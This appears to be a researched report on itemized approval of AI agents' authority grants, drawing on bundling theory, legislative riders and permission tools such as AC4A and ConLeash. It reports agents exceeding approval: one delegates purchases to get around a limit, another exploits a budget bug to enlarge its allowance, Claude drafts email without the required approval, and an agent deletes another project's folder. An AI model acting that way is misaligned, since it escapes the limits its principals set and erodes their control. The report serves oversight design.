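# Itemized Approval of AI Authority Grants

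## What an AI authority grant is and how such grants are approved today

An authority grant is a decision that lets an AI system do, access, spend or decide something it could not before. For example, a user might let an assistant read their email, or a company might let software place orders without a manager's signature. Requests for such grants often bundle several changes in authority with a benefit that people want, and approvers must accept or reject the whole package. Itemized approval splits the package into separate decisions, so that approvers can accept some changes and refuse others.

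The requester is whoever asks for the grant, which may be the AI system itself, its developer, or the organisation that runs it. The approver is whoever has the authority to accept or refuse the request. An item is one change in authority that an approver could accept or refuse on its own. A bundle is several items, or items and benefits, that the approver must accept or refuse together. Most of the AI systems involved today are agents, programs in which a language model chooses and runs software tools step by step to reach a goal someone has set.

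### Authority, permission, grant and approval

Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, use "authority" to mean all the resources that a person or program may access and all the effects that it may produce. A permission is one unit of authority, either one allowed operation or one kind of access. A grant gives the agent part of the user's authority under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. An approval is an explicit confirmation from a user or a designated reviewer that either allows one sensitive operation or expands the grant. Itemized approval concerns the approvals that expand a grant.

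Their running example illustrates the difference between settling a detail within a grant and needing new authority. A user asks an assistant to write a report and send it to a partner's contact person. The assistant finds in a trusted directory that the contact is Alice and sends her the report, which only settles a detail within the grant. If a document the assistant reads contains a request to copy Bob, sending him the report needs new authority, because the user never agreed to a further recipient. The mail tool can send to either address, so an agent's abilities reveal little about its permissions. The grant's scope sets those permissions by specifying which resources, actions, amounts, recipients and period the grant covers.

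### Permissions, autonomy and resources

An AI system's authority can grow in three ways that are easy to confuse. The system may gain permissions, which determine what it can access, autonomy, which lets it do more without asking, or resources (money, computing power, or copies of itself).

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a separate choice from which tools the agent has. An agent that runs unsupervised all day but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and little reach, while one that has many tools but keeps stopping for feedback has low autonomy and wide reach. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add a five-step scale for reach, from reasoning over text that the user supplies to making payments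 and final filings that are hard to undo. They also argue that autonomy and reach constrain each other, because humans who check less often can correct fewer errors, so an agent with more autonomy needs a narrower reach. If that is right, a request that raises both at once deserves particular care, since it removes the check that made the wider reach tolerable.

Autonomy labels can also hide a new permission. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale in which level A3 lets a system take consequential actions by itself within fixed bounds, while A4 also lets it delegate authority to subordinate systems. An approver who agrees to "one level up" from A3 is therefore allowing the system to delegate, which it could not do in any form before.

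Resources matter because they increase what an agent can do with its other permissions. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that an agent with more compute can run larger swarms with more reasoning steps and more memory. An agent can also get around a limit by delegating. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that passes the job to two purchasing agents, each of which may buy one item, so together they can buy two. *Concordat* (2026) describes a programming framework for agents that addresses this problem with budgets for tokens (the units of text a model processes), tool calls and dollars. When one agent hands work to another, the framework subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's. This bookkeeping is easy to get wrong. An earlier version of the framework accepted negative amounts, which let an agent enlarge its own allowance by splitting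 it.

### An invented request from a purchasing agent

Suppose a small shop uses an AI purchasing agent. The agent drafts orders to the shop's existing suppliers, and the owner checks and pays for each one. The agent's screen then shows an option called "overnight restocking", which lets the agent order stock while the shop is closed. The owner can turn it on with one click, but that click also gives the agent a payment credential with no spending limit, the right to add suppliers, and permission to act without notifying the owner.

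The credential is an increase in resources, the right to add suppliers is a permission, and being allowed to act without notice is autonomy. The owner has to approve or reject all three together to decide on one benefit, overnight restocking. The screen doesn't show whether restocking overnight requires any of them.

The case is invented, but retailers have already begun using AI to decide what to order and to deal with suppliers, according to Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026). The uncapped credential is the least typical part of the case. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a wallet for agents, made by the payments company Stripe, that issues a one-time card or token which can carry limits on amount, currency and merchant. The customer reviews every spend request, though Stripe plans to let people set spending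 limits and choose when an agent may act without further approval. Stripe also separates two decisions that the shop's button combines. The customer first authorises the agent, and the agent then files a separate request for each purchase, according to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*. Walmart announced in October 2026 that its customers could either approve each purchase or let an agent buy up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Capped credentials are thus ordinary products, and the shop owner could reasonably ask for one.

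### Who asks and who approves

At the lowest level, the approver is a user responding to a prompt. Claude Duet, an agent that the AI company Anthropic released as a preview in October 2026, works through a user's connected accounts while the user is away. It must ask every time before it makes a payment or creates an account, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026). Anthropic keeps some actions, such as trading securities, off limits even if the user approves.

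In workplaces, an administrator often decides for everyone else. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Tag gives AI agents independent identities* (2026) describes an assistant for shared workspaces whose tools and permissions an administrator sets for each channel. If the channel's settings allow it, a worker who cannot open a code repository directly can ask the assistant to read it, so the administrator's grant to the AI system also widens some people's access. Autonomy can also require an administrator's consent. In auto mode, a setting for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, software reviews actions in the user's place. At launch, teams needed an administrator's approval to use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026).

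Approval can also happen above the administrator, at the level of the organisation. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure from the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first assess what a system is technically capable of on a five-level scale, and the result caps the autonomy the company may allow. They then choose the allowed level based on the possible impact, whether people can reverse the system's actions, and who answers for failures, so a very capable system may be allowed little autonomy. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay in the lower three levels. At the top level, people set policies and the agent makes operational decisions without human involvement. Senior management or a board would probably need to approve a grant at that level.

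Outsiders can also influence approval. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* summarises a government framework that advises organisations to limit agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data, and to define checkpoints that require human approval. Feng and colleagues propose that a third-party body issue "autonomy certificates" describing how independently an agent behaves. A government could also make voters the approvers by asking them whether an AI system should take over some public power.

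Researchers have directly tested permission prompts in AI agents, but the evidence on boards and public votes comes from voting theory, ballot law and shareholder voting. Applying that evidence to AI systems is an inference.

### Why requests come in bundles

Developers may bundle permissions without intending to mislead approvers. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes the trade-off they face, in which broad permissions expose authority that the task does not need, while narrow ones produce more approval requests. Reviewing each request takes an approver time and attention, and some software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) preferred blanket permissions.

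An agent may find out which files or services a task requires only after it has looked at some of them, as Zhou and Zhang point out, so a developer who wants the task to finish has reason to ask for more access than it may need. They recommend grouping related operations into one request where the scope is clear, to spare the user repeated questions. Software packaging can also broaden what a user approves. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that "skills", the add-ons that teach an agent a new kind of task, can bundle their own tools, so installing one can bring third-party programs into the system.

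These explanations account for bundling but do not establish that any particular item belongs in the request. The developer of the shop's agent may have asked for an uncapped credential only because it was simpler to build, and the owner would face the same risk as if the agent needed it.

### Current practice in AI agents

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the fullest account of how users now state their permissions. Between April and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner collected 21 proposed systems that let permissions differ from user to user, nearly all of them from research papers, and sorted them by what the user has to do.

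| How the user states a policy | What that involves | Proposed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language | Writing the rule in ordinary sentences | 6 |
| Fixed options | Picking from a list such as always, once or never | 5 |
| No statement | The system predicts a policy from the user's request or other context | 5 |
| Security labels | Marking information as private or public | 3 |
| Structured rules | Combining predefined actions and conditions | 2 |
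| Own code | Writing a program that serves as the policy | 1 |

The counts add up to 22 because one system accepts both sentences and fixed options. Michael and Roesner looked for three properties in these designs: little effort for the user, policies with a formal basis, and enforcement that does not depend on a language model's judgement. None of the 21 systems fully achieves all three.

Michael and Roesner then tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They granted each a few permissions where it offered any, such as access to a test Gmail account, and gave it tasks under every available setting. Four of the five offered fixed options and relied at least partly on asking the user during the task. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action a permission covered, and they found no way to approve anything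 in advance.

The usual alternative to constant prompts was an automated reviewer, a language model that evaluates actions in the user's place. In Codex the reviewer was off by default, and users who wanted it for one tool had to turn it on for every tool in the session. Claude offered "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval" for each permission, but under "Needs approval" it sometimes created an email draft without asking. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. In agent mode, ChatGPT controlled a remote browser for which they could not set any permissions, and it opened Gmail freely.

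They conclude that commercial agents push users towards either many prompts, which cause fatigue, or automated review over which users have little control. They base this on five closed-source products from two companies, studied at one moment in a market that changes quickly. Coding agents come closer to a middle ground. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that existing coding agents combine automated review with permission rules that users can reuse. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a mode sets how much the agent does without asking, and separate rules allow or block particular tools. This comes close to treating autonomy and permissions as separate items.

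### Single actions and standing permissions

Most approval prompts cover one action. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a hypothetical employee who asks an assistant to get her viewing access to one dashboard. Her confirmation lets the assistant submit only that request and gives it no lasting authority. The confirmation expires if unused, and a request for a different dashboard needs a new one.

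A standing permission is a grant that also covers later actions, so the AI does not have to ask again. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes reserving such permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks whose effects are easy to reverse. For sensitive systems, it proposes access that lasts only as long as the task, with human or third-party approval where appropriate.

The two kinds of decision can appear on one screen. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows a prompt that appears when the agent wants to run a project's tests. The user can say yes, say yes and stop the prompts for that family of commands, say yes and switch to auto mode, or say no. A plain yes covers one run of the tests. The "don't ask again" answer saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in that project, and if the command joins several commands, one click may save up to five rules. Switching to auto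 mode lets a classifier make later decisions, including those unrelated to tests. As a safeguard, the "don't ask again" answer appears only when the prompt can display everything that answer would allow.

Users may not notice which kind of decision they are making. Michael and Roesner cite a survey of 18 web agents by Zhang and Wang, who found a gap between the "interaction-level" authorisations that users select and the broader "system-level" ones that take effect. The shop owner's button grants only the broader kind. The screen shows no order to inspect, and pressing the button approves every order the agent may place on later nights, including orders from suppliers the owner has never heard of.

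## How a bundle wins approval for powers that would fail alone

The shop owner in the invented example can dislike all three powers that come with overnight restocking and still approve the bundle, if she values restocking more than she minds the powers. A requester who understands this can add a rider, an item that would fail alone but passes because it is attached to something popular. The theory of riders comes from economics and political science, and the real cases below come from legislatures and referendums.

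### A take-it-or-leave-it offer to one approver

Let b be the value of the benefit to the approver, and c the harm to her from the attached authority, in risk and lost control. If refusing leaves her no better or worse off, she gains by accepting whenever b is greater than c. The requester can therefore keep adding authority until c is almost as large as b.

Suppose overnight restocking is worth $300 a month to the shop owner, but she can get it only as part of a package. She puts the cost of the uncapped credential at $150 a month, the right to add suppliers at $90, and the agent's freedom to act without telling her at $40. These costs total $280, so she accepts the package and comes out $20 ahead. Restocking alone would have left her $300 ahead.

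Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out this logic for public spending. In their model an official, the "agenda setter", proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a fallback fixed by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget. The setter wants to spend as much as possible and knows what each voter would accept. Only the setter can make proposals, so voters cannot hold out for the budget they like best. The setter therefore asks for the largest sum that a majority still finds no worse than the fallback.

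The setter gets more when the fallback is worse. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Under standard cost-benefit analysis, the size of the new bridge would not depend on the condition of the old one. In the model, voters approve a more expensive bridge when the old one is worse, and if the old one is bad enough, they approve more than any of them wants to spend.

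The shop owner's fallback is the ordering service she already has. If the developer could threaten to withdraw that service, worth perhaps $200 a month to her, refusing would cost her $200. She would then accept up to $500 of unwanted authority for the same $300 benefit. Expiry dates can create a similar threat. Romer and Rosenthal warned that forcing agencies to justify their budgets from zero might strengthen the agencies, since few legislators would let an important program lapse. If the benefit of an AI grant ended when the grant expired, the requester would have the same leverage at each renewal.

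Before 1987, an Oregon school district whose voters rejected its proposed levy often fell back to zero or very low spending. From 1987 through 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in nominal terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that the safety net made it much harder for districts to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. This supports the part of the theory about fallbacks, but it doesn't show how voters treat a mix of things they do and don't want, because a school budget is a single quantity.

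In the model, the requester also knows b exactly and faces only one vote, advantages it may not have in practice. A developer who overestimates how much the owner wants restocking will ask for too much and lose the sale. An owner who expects a better offer next month, or a competitor's product without the extra powers, has good reason to refuse a package that would leave her $20 ahead.

### A vote of nine managers

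With several approvers, the requester only has to leave enough of them better off to win the vote. Suppose nine managers vote by simple majority on a request to let an AI system process invoices overnight. The request would also let the system sign contracts, a power none of them wants it to have. The managers fall into three groups of three, and the table gives the value of each item to each manager on a common scale.

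| Managers | Invoices (benefit) | Contracts (authority) | Both together | Vote on the bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, each | +5 | -2 | +3 | Yes |
| Group B, each | +4 | -3 | +1 | Yes |
| Group C, each | +1 | -4 | -3 | No |
| All nine, total | +30 | -27 | +3 | Passes 6-3 |

The bundle passes 6-3, including the authority to sign contracts, and the managers gain a total of 3 points. In separate votes, the invoices would have passed 9-0, the contracts would have failed 0-9, and the managers would have gained a total of 30 points.

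The bundle would still pass 6-3 if the authority did 30 percent more harm to every manager, because those in group B would each still gain 0.1 points. But the nine managers together would now lose 5.1 points compared with approving nothing.

A unanimity rule would have protected the managers better. Managers in group C gain only 1 point from the invoices, so they would veto any bundle with more than a quarter of the original authority. But one manager could also block a benefit that the other eight want.

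This assumes separable preferences, meaning that a manager's view of the contracts does not depend on what happens to the invoices. It also treats a point for one manager as equal to a point for another, which affects the totals but not the votes.

### An agenda setter who wants the unpopular side of everything

Jones, Chervenak and Christakis (2023), in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, studied how much damage a hostile agenda setter could do by bundling issues. In their model, voters decide yes-or-no issues by majority. Each voter's preference on one issue doesn't depend on how the others are decided, every issue matters equally to every voter, and everyone votes sincerely. The agenda setter has no vote but knows all the voters' preferences, and wants the minority's side to win on every issue.

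Random bundles are fairly harmless. On average, the group's decision on one is slightly better for the group than the opposite decision, and one vote takes less time than many. Splitting the bundle at random into k parts multiplies this average gain by roughly the square root of k, so four parts roughly double it.

Results differ when the setter designs the bundle. In one example, seven voters face nine measures, seven of which have 4-3 support. That support is spread evenly, so each voter likes four measures and dislikes five. All seven voters therefore reject the bundle, and the seven measures with majority support fail.

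If we reverse every preference in that example, each voter likes five items and dislikes four. The bundle then passes 7-0, even though seven of its nine items would have lost 3-4 on their own. In the same way, a board could unanimously approve an AI system's request for authority even though most of the powers in it lacked majority support.

Splitting a bundle into a few parts doesn't reliably solve the problem. Jones and colleagues construct a case with 13 voters and 21 issues, 11 of which have majority support. Even if someone sorts the issues into a popular bundle and an unpopular one, the popular bundle fails 2-11 and the unpopular one passes 10-3. The outcome on all 21 issues is then the opposite of what a majority wants.

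These examples are artificial, so Jones and colleagues also used real Americans' answers to a 2020 election survey. They assembled 1,000 imaginary committees, each with 10 Democrats, 10 Republicans and 11 others, and searched every way of bundling 11 political issues. For every committee they found a set of bundles that defeated the majority on most issues, usually seven or eight of the 11 and ten in the worst case.

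Some of their choices made manipulation easier. They dropped the four issues with the most agreement, and they excluded anyone who was neutral on any of the remaining 11, which left about a tenth of the original respondents. The setter also needs to know how each voter feels about each issue. A committee chair may know this about colleagues, but a software company selling the same agent to thousands of firms probably doesn't know it about their boards.

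The model also leaves out the trade-off that led the nine managers to approve the contracts. Its voters weigh all issues equally, so none of them accepts something they mildly dislike to get something they badly want. *Why Trump's 'One Big Beautiful Bill' Is Bad for Democracy* (Jones and Christakis, 2025) does rely on this trade-off, describing a voter who cares deeply about tax cuts and gives way on immigration and energy. The 2023 results show that a setter can do a great deal of harm even without it.

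### When slicing works better than bundling

A proposer can also cut a policy into pieces and attach each piece to something different. Câmara and Eguia (2017), in *Slicing and Bundling*, model a proposer who wants to pass as much of her platform as possible. They assume that voters act strategically, that half a policy has half the effect, that preferences are separable, and that everyone knows everyone else's preferences.

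Their main example has three voters and three policies, on education, gun control and taxes. Each voter gains 3 from a different policy and loses 2 from each of the others. In separate votes, all three policies fail 1-2. A bill that combines education and gun control passes 2-1, because two voters each gain 3 and lose 2. No policy is then left to pair with taxes, and a bill containing all three would fail 0-3 because every voter would lose 1 overall. By bundling whole policies, the proposer can pass two of the three.

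She gets all three policies passed by cutting each in half and writing three bills, each of which pairs half of one policy with half of another. Each bill passes 2-1 because it leaves two voters half a point ahead. After the third vote, the whole platform is law and each voter has lost 1 point, which is why they would have rejected it as a single bill.

If voters would accept the whole platform in one bill, the proposer has no need to split it. Splitting helps when they would not, and when a popular policy has more appeal than it needs to get one unpopular policy passed with it. The proposer can then divide the popular policy among several bills and use the surplus appeal to pass other unpopular policies. Câmara and Eguia prove that under simple majority, except in the trivial cases where everything or nothing can pass, the bills that pass leave a majority of voters no better off than before.

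One of their results is awkward for itemized approval. If all voters rank the policies in the same order, the voters do at least as well when the proposer may submit only one bill as when she may submit several. Câmara and Eguia present this as theoretical support for omnibus bills, which put many policies to a single vote. But their proposer chooses both how to split policies and which pieces to combine. If she could not combine them, splitting would not help her, because a piece of an unpopular policy is as unpopular as the whole. In the example, each half-policy would fail 1-2 on its own.

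If a board refuses to let an AI system spend money across the whole firm, the system's vendor could offer each department a service it wants with a share of the spending authority attached. Splitting a request therefore gives little protection if the requester decides what goes into each part.

Voters who recognize the tactic may not escape it either. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows that even when voters are far-sighted, an agenda setter who can adapt each proposal to the result of the last vote gets her favourite outcome, given enough rounds. Earlier theorists had concluded that far-sighted voters limit the setter's power. The result holds if, for every other outcome, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. Under majority rule, the ability to offer side payments always creates such alternatives, and three rounds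 are then enough. The result also depends on a deadline. In other models the paper cites, voters can reopen a decision indefinitely, and the setter has much less power.

### The US Senate's vote on state AI laws

When Jones and Christakis wrote their essay in January 2025, the "big beautiful bill" was a plan to combine immigration, energy and tax policy. The bill that followed also came to include a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The moratorium would have taken authority away from state governments without giving any AI system a new permission, but it is relevant here because senators voted separately on an item that had been part of a package.

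The House passed its version, moratorium included, in May 2025. The Senate handled the bill under a budget procedure in which the Byrd Rule restricts provisions that aren't mainly about the budget. To satisfy that rule, Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, linked it to federal broadband money. States would have had to pause their AI regulation to remain eligible for additional funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. The Senate parliamentarian concluded that this version complied, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

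Senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. Cruz said the condition applied only to states that took a share of $500 million in new funds for AI. Senator Maria Cantwell replied that the wording would let the Commerce Department take back money it had already committed from the $42.45 billion program, as Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025) reports. If Cantwell was right, the condition threatened broadband money that states were already counting on, and so would have worsened their fallback in the way Romer and Rosenthal describe.

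Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that linking the moratorium to funding backfired, because advocacy groups could warn that the full $42 billion was in danger. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the proposal. On July 1 the Senate voted 99-1 to remove the moratorium, then passed the remaining bill 51-50 with the vice president breaking the tie.

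The House had passed the moratorium inside a package, but only one senator voted to keep it when the Senate considered it separately. But the 99-1 vote overstates how many senators sincerely opposed it. Cruz himself voted to remove it. A day earlier he had a deal with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a leading Republican opponent, to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws. Blackburn withdrew that night, and Cruz said on the Senate floor that the deal would otherwise have passed "easily". Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, also reports momentum behind the compromise. Once it collapsed, supporters had little reason to vote for a moratorium that was bound to fail. The models of sincere voting do not fit this vote, and the number of senators who would have backed a milder version is unknown.

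The moratorium might not have become law even if it had stayed in the bill. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that its removal resolved a sticking point for some conservative Republicans. The final vote was 51-50, so one more defection would have defeated the entire bill. A rider can lose votes for the bill it is attached to, which gives the bill's supporters a reason to drop it.

### Later attempts to attach preemption to other bills

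Supporters kept looking for a bill that could carry preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. In December 2025 they tried the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise then said that it "wasn't the best place" for the provision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). In remarks quoted by PYMNTS, Scalise gave a fair description of why legislators use riders, saying that preemption required "a separate coalition" but that "if you can add it, that's great".

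On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also restored the link to broadband funding without a vote in Congress, making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the BEAD money.

In 2026 supporters of preemption turned from attaching it to must-pass bills to pairing it with popular causes. Blackburn had objected in 2025 that Congress should not block state laws before it had protected children online. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes a bill she proposed in March 2026 that joined preemption to child safety and to people's rights over their own voice and likeness. This looks more like a bargain than the earlier attempts did, since a former opponent got something she had asked for.

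The combination worried even some who favour preemption. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, wanted Congress to pass preemption on its own and warned that the pairing could "sabotage the ongoing debate" on each issue, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*. In August a Senate committee advanced the Kids Online Safety Act and three other children's bills as separate measures. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote on the Kids Online Safety Act before the November elections.

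The leading proposal is now the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan outlined a revision that would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a preemption statute.

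These failures suggest that attaching a measure to a popular or urgent one is not enough to get it passed when opponents are organised and know what the package contains. Governors and attorneys general read the moratorium's text and campaigned against it for weeks. Few people do the same kind of work on behalf of a shop owner looking at a settings screen. The case is also famous because the rider failed, and riders that pass unnoticed rarely get this much coverage.

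### Venezuela's two votes on term limits

Bundling can also defeat an item that later wins alone. In December 2007, Venezuelans voted on a constitutional reform that would have ended the limit on presidential terms. The package also contained measures with wide appeal, such as a shorter working day. The ballot divided the reform into two blocks, and both lost. President Hugo Chávez had proposed Block A, which included the change to term limits. With 94 percent of tallies reported, it had 49.34 percent in favour and 50.65 percent against (Quico 2007, *CNE 2nd Bulletin*). The gap was about 117,000 votes.

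In February 2009 the government put term limits to a separate vote and won by 54.85 percent to 45.14 percent (Kireev, *Venezuela. Constitutional Referendum 2009*). Anyone who saw the 2007 package as popular measures carrying an unpopular rider would have expected the government to lose.

The arithmetic of bundling can account for the failure of the 2007 reform. A package fails when a majority dislikes its unwanted parts more than it likes the wanted ones, and the reform may have contained too much that voters disliked. Voters may also give disliked parts extra weight. *All or Nothing* (2026) reports a survey experiment on three real American ballot measures, each with several provisions, which found a negativity bias in how people judged them. The bias was strongest for the most complex and least polarised measure. If approvers of AI systems react in the same way, a requester has less room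 to add unwanted authority than the sum of b and c suggests.

The two Venezuelan votes were not a controlled comparison. The 2009 question covered governors, mayors and legislators as well as the president, which may have won over politicians who had nothing to gain in 2007. About two million more people voted in 2009, according to Venezuelanalysis' *Venezuelans Vote to Eliminate Two-Term Limit on All Elected Office* (2009). Opinion may also have shifted in the 14 months between the votes.

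The 2007 ballot let voters accept one block and refuse the other, but few seem to have done so. Support for Block B was 48.99 percent, only about a third of a percentage point below Block A. Most voters apparently judged the reform as a whole, or the president behind it.

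## Writing the request as a list of changes in authority

An approver can refuse a rider only if she knows the request contains it. Itemized approval therefore begins by listing everything that would change if the shop owner pressed the "overnight restocking" button.

### Comparing authority before and after approval

Someone records what the system may do now, then what it could do after approval, and writes down each difference as an item.

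The record of current authority should include the checks people do, because a request can remove a check without adding any tool or permission. The shop owner now looks at every order before it goes out. If she stops, the agent can commit the shop to purchases without her review, even though its software and suppliers stay the same.

The record of future authority should cover everything the system could do, not just what the requester expects it to do. The developer may expect the agent to spend about $400 a night, but if the credential has no spending limit, the developer should write "no limit".

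For each item, the list should state its scope (resources, actions, amounts, recipients and period), whether the system could pass the power to another agent, and whether anyone could undo the result. If the request leaves one of these details open, it is safest to assume that no restriction exists. A power with no stated end date, for example, lasts until someone withdraws it.

### The purchasing agent's full list

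The shop's settings screen named one benefit and three powers. To complete the list, suppose that the payment credential works like a stored card, so any program that holds it can pay any merchant at any hour. The agent can currently read the shop's stock records and draft orders to existing suppliers, and nothing else. Approval would add these powers:

| New power (action and resource) | Limit | Recipients | Can anyone undo it? | On the screen? |
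|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send orders that the owner has not checked | None on quantity | Existing suppliers | Usually, until the goods ship | Yes, as the benefit |
| Pay with the shop's money | None | Any merchant | Only if the merchant refunds | Yes |
| Pay during opening hours as well as overnight | None | Any merchant | Only if the merchant refunds | No |
| Buy things other than stock | None | Any merchant | Only if the merchant refunds | No |
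| Add suppliers | None on number | Any business | Yes, but earlier orders stand | Yes |
| Give the shop's address and order details to new suppliers | None | Any business the agent adds | No | No |
| Accept a supplier's terms, such as a repeat delivery | None | Any supplier | Depends on the terms | No |
| Act without notifying the owner | None | Not applicable | Notices can resume, but losses may already have occurred | Yes |
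| Hand the credential or a purchasing job to another agent | None | Any agent | Only by cancelling the credential | No |

All nine powers last until the owner switches the option off, since the screen gives no end date. Any agent that received the credential could spend as freely as the original agent.

Five of the nine powers do not appear on the screen. The developer may not have thought about them, because they result from missing restrictions on the credential and the supplier setting.

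A list of separate items can still hide what they do together. Adding a supplier is fairly harmless today, because the owner checks each order. With an uncapped credential and no notices, the agent could pay any amount to a business it had added an hour earlier. The owner should see that combination in a note under the table rather than as a separate item, because she can only prevent it by refusing one of its parts.

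### Subtracting existing permissions with AC4A

Software can work out some of these differences. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes an access control system in which each application arranges its resources as a tree. In a calendar, for example, a year contains months and a month contains days. A permission pairs one branch of the tree with an action, such as reading or creating events.

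When an agent tries to use the calendar, the application reports which permissions that call needs. A function then subtracts what the user has already granted:

Need − Have = Remaining

Suppose an agent tries to read events from January 1 to February 15, but the user has granted read access only for January. AC4A subtracts the granted dates from the requested ones, which leaves February 1 to 15. It blocks the call and displays this remainder, so the user can see what she would have to add. It repeats the subtraction for each action, so permission to read February's events would not let the agent delete them.

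AC4A makes this comparison for one call at a time. An approver could apply the same subtraction to a whole request by treating the system's current authority as "Have" and its authority after approval as "Need". The remainder would be the list of items. Sharma and Grossman have not tested this extension of their design.

The subtraction depends on how accurately the application describes itself. It can safely overstate the remainder, which at worst causes an unnecessary refusal, but it must never leave anything out, and AC4A cannot check whether it does. If a calendar application lists a call as reading only January when it also reads half of February, the agent gets the extra two weeks without permission. On web pages, AC4A hides only the elements that someone has linked to a permission, so the agent can see everything else.

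Under this design, a record of current authority can go out of date. If a calendar application adds a section for working hours under each day, anyone who already has access to a day gets access to the new section too. Grants can also overlap, so a user who gave an agent access to October and later to all of 2026 can withdraw the October permission without taking away any access. The record should therefore describe what all the existing grants allow together.

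Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A on a tic-tac-toe game and on a flight booking that involves Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. These demonstrations show that the approach can work with real websites, but they don't measure how often applications would describe themselves wrongly.

### Checking calls against earlier consent with ConLeash

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which a user approves a tool for one purpose and the agent later uses it for another. With an ordinary "Always Allow" button, a user who lets an agent search a sales folder also lets it search her whole home directory, because both searches use the same tool. The paper's software, ConLeash, sits between an agent and the tools it reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside services.

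ConLeash describes each tool call in four parts:

- where the input comes from
- where the output goes
- whether the data is sensitive
- what effects the call has, such as reading, writing, deleting or running a program

The possible values range from narrow to broad. A single file is narrower than its folder, which is narrower than the whole computer, and permission to read is narrower than permission to read and write. Earlier consent covers a new call only if the call is no broader in any of the four parts. If the user has allowed reading in the sales folder, another search there goes ahead, but searching the home directory or trying to delete a file requires asking the user again.

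ConLeash's test is stricter than AC4A's in one respect, because a single earlier rule must cover the whole call, whereas AC4A can combine several grants to cover it. If several rules each cover the call, ConLeash applies the narrowest, and if the narrowest rules conflict, it asks the user.

The user's answer can become a new rule, and ConLeash offers several scopes for it, such as this file, this folder or everything under the project. Users can also write prohibitions in ordinary language, for example that the agent must never send files from outside the project folder to external recipients, and later approvals can't override them. ConLeash also tracks sensitive data as the agent handles it. If an agent compresses a sensitive file and tries to email the archive, the archive still counts as sensitive. This catches some combinations of actions that would look harmless individually.

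Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls based on 13 real MCP servers. It let 98.3 percent of harmless calls through without a question and caught 99.4 percent of escalations. A language model wrote the sequences and the researchers reviewed them, so the sequences may be tidier than real work. ConLeash made every decision correctly in 96.1 percent of single-server sequences, but only 82.6 percent of those that combined servers.

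They then replayed 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. The sessions contained 1,435 tool calls, of which 291 went beyond what the user had earlier approved. ConLeash caught 278 of these, or 95.5 percent. "Always Allow" permissions caught none. Claude Code's auto mode caught six, but it checks whether an action is dangerous in itself and does not compare it with earlier consent. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another. Auto mode treated this as an ordinary file operation, while ConLeash flagged it.

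The researchers used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary to identify the 291 crossings. The result therefore shows that the software applies that definition well to real work, but the users might not have objected to all 291 calls.

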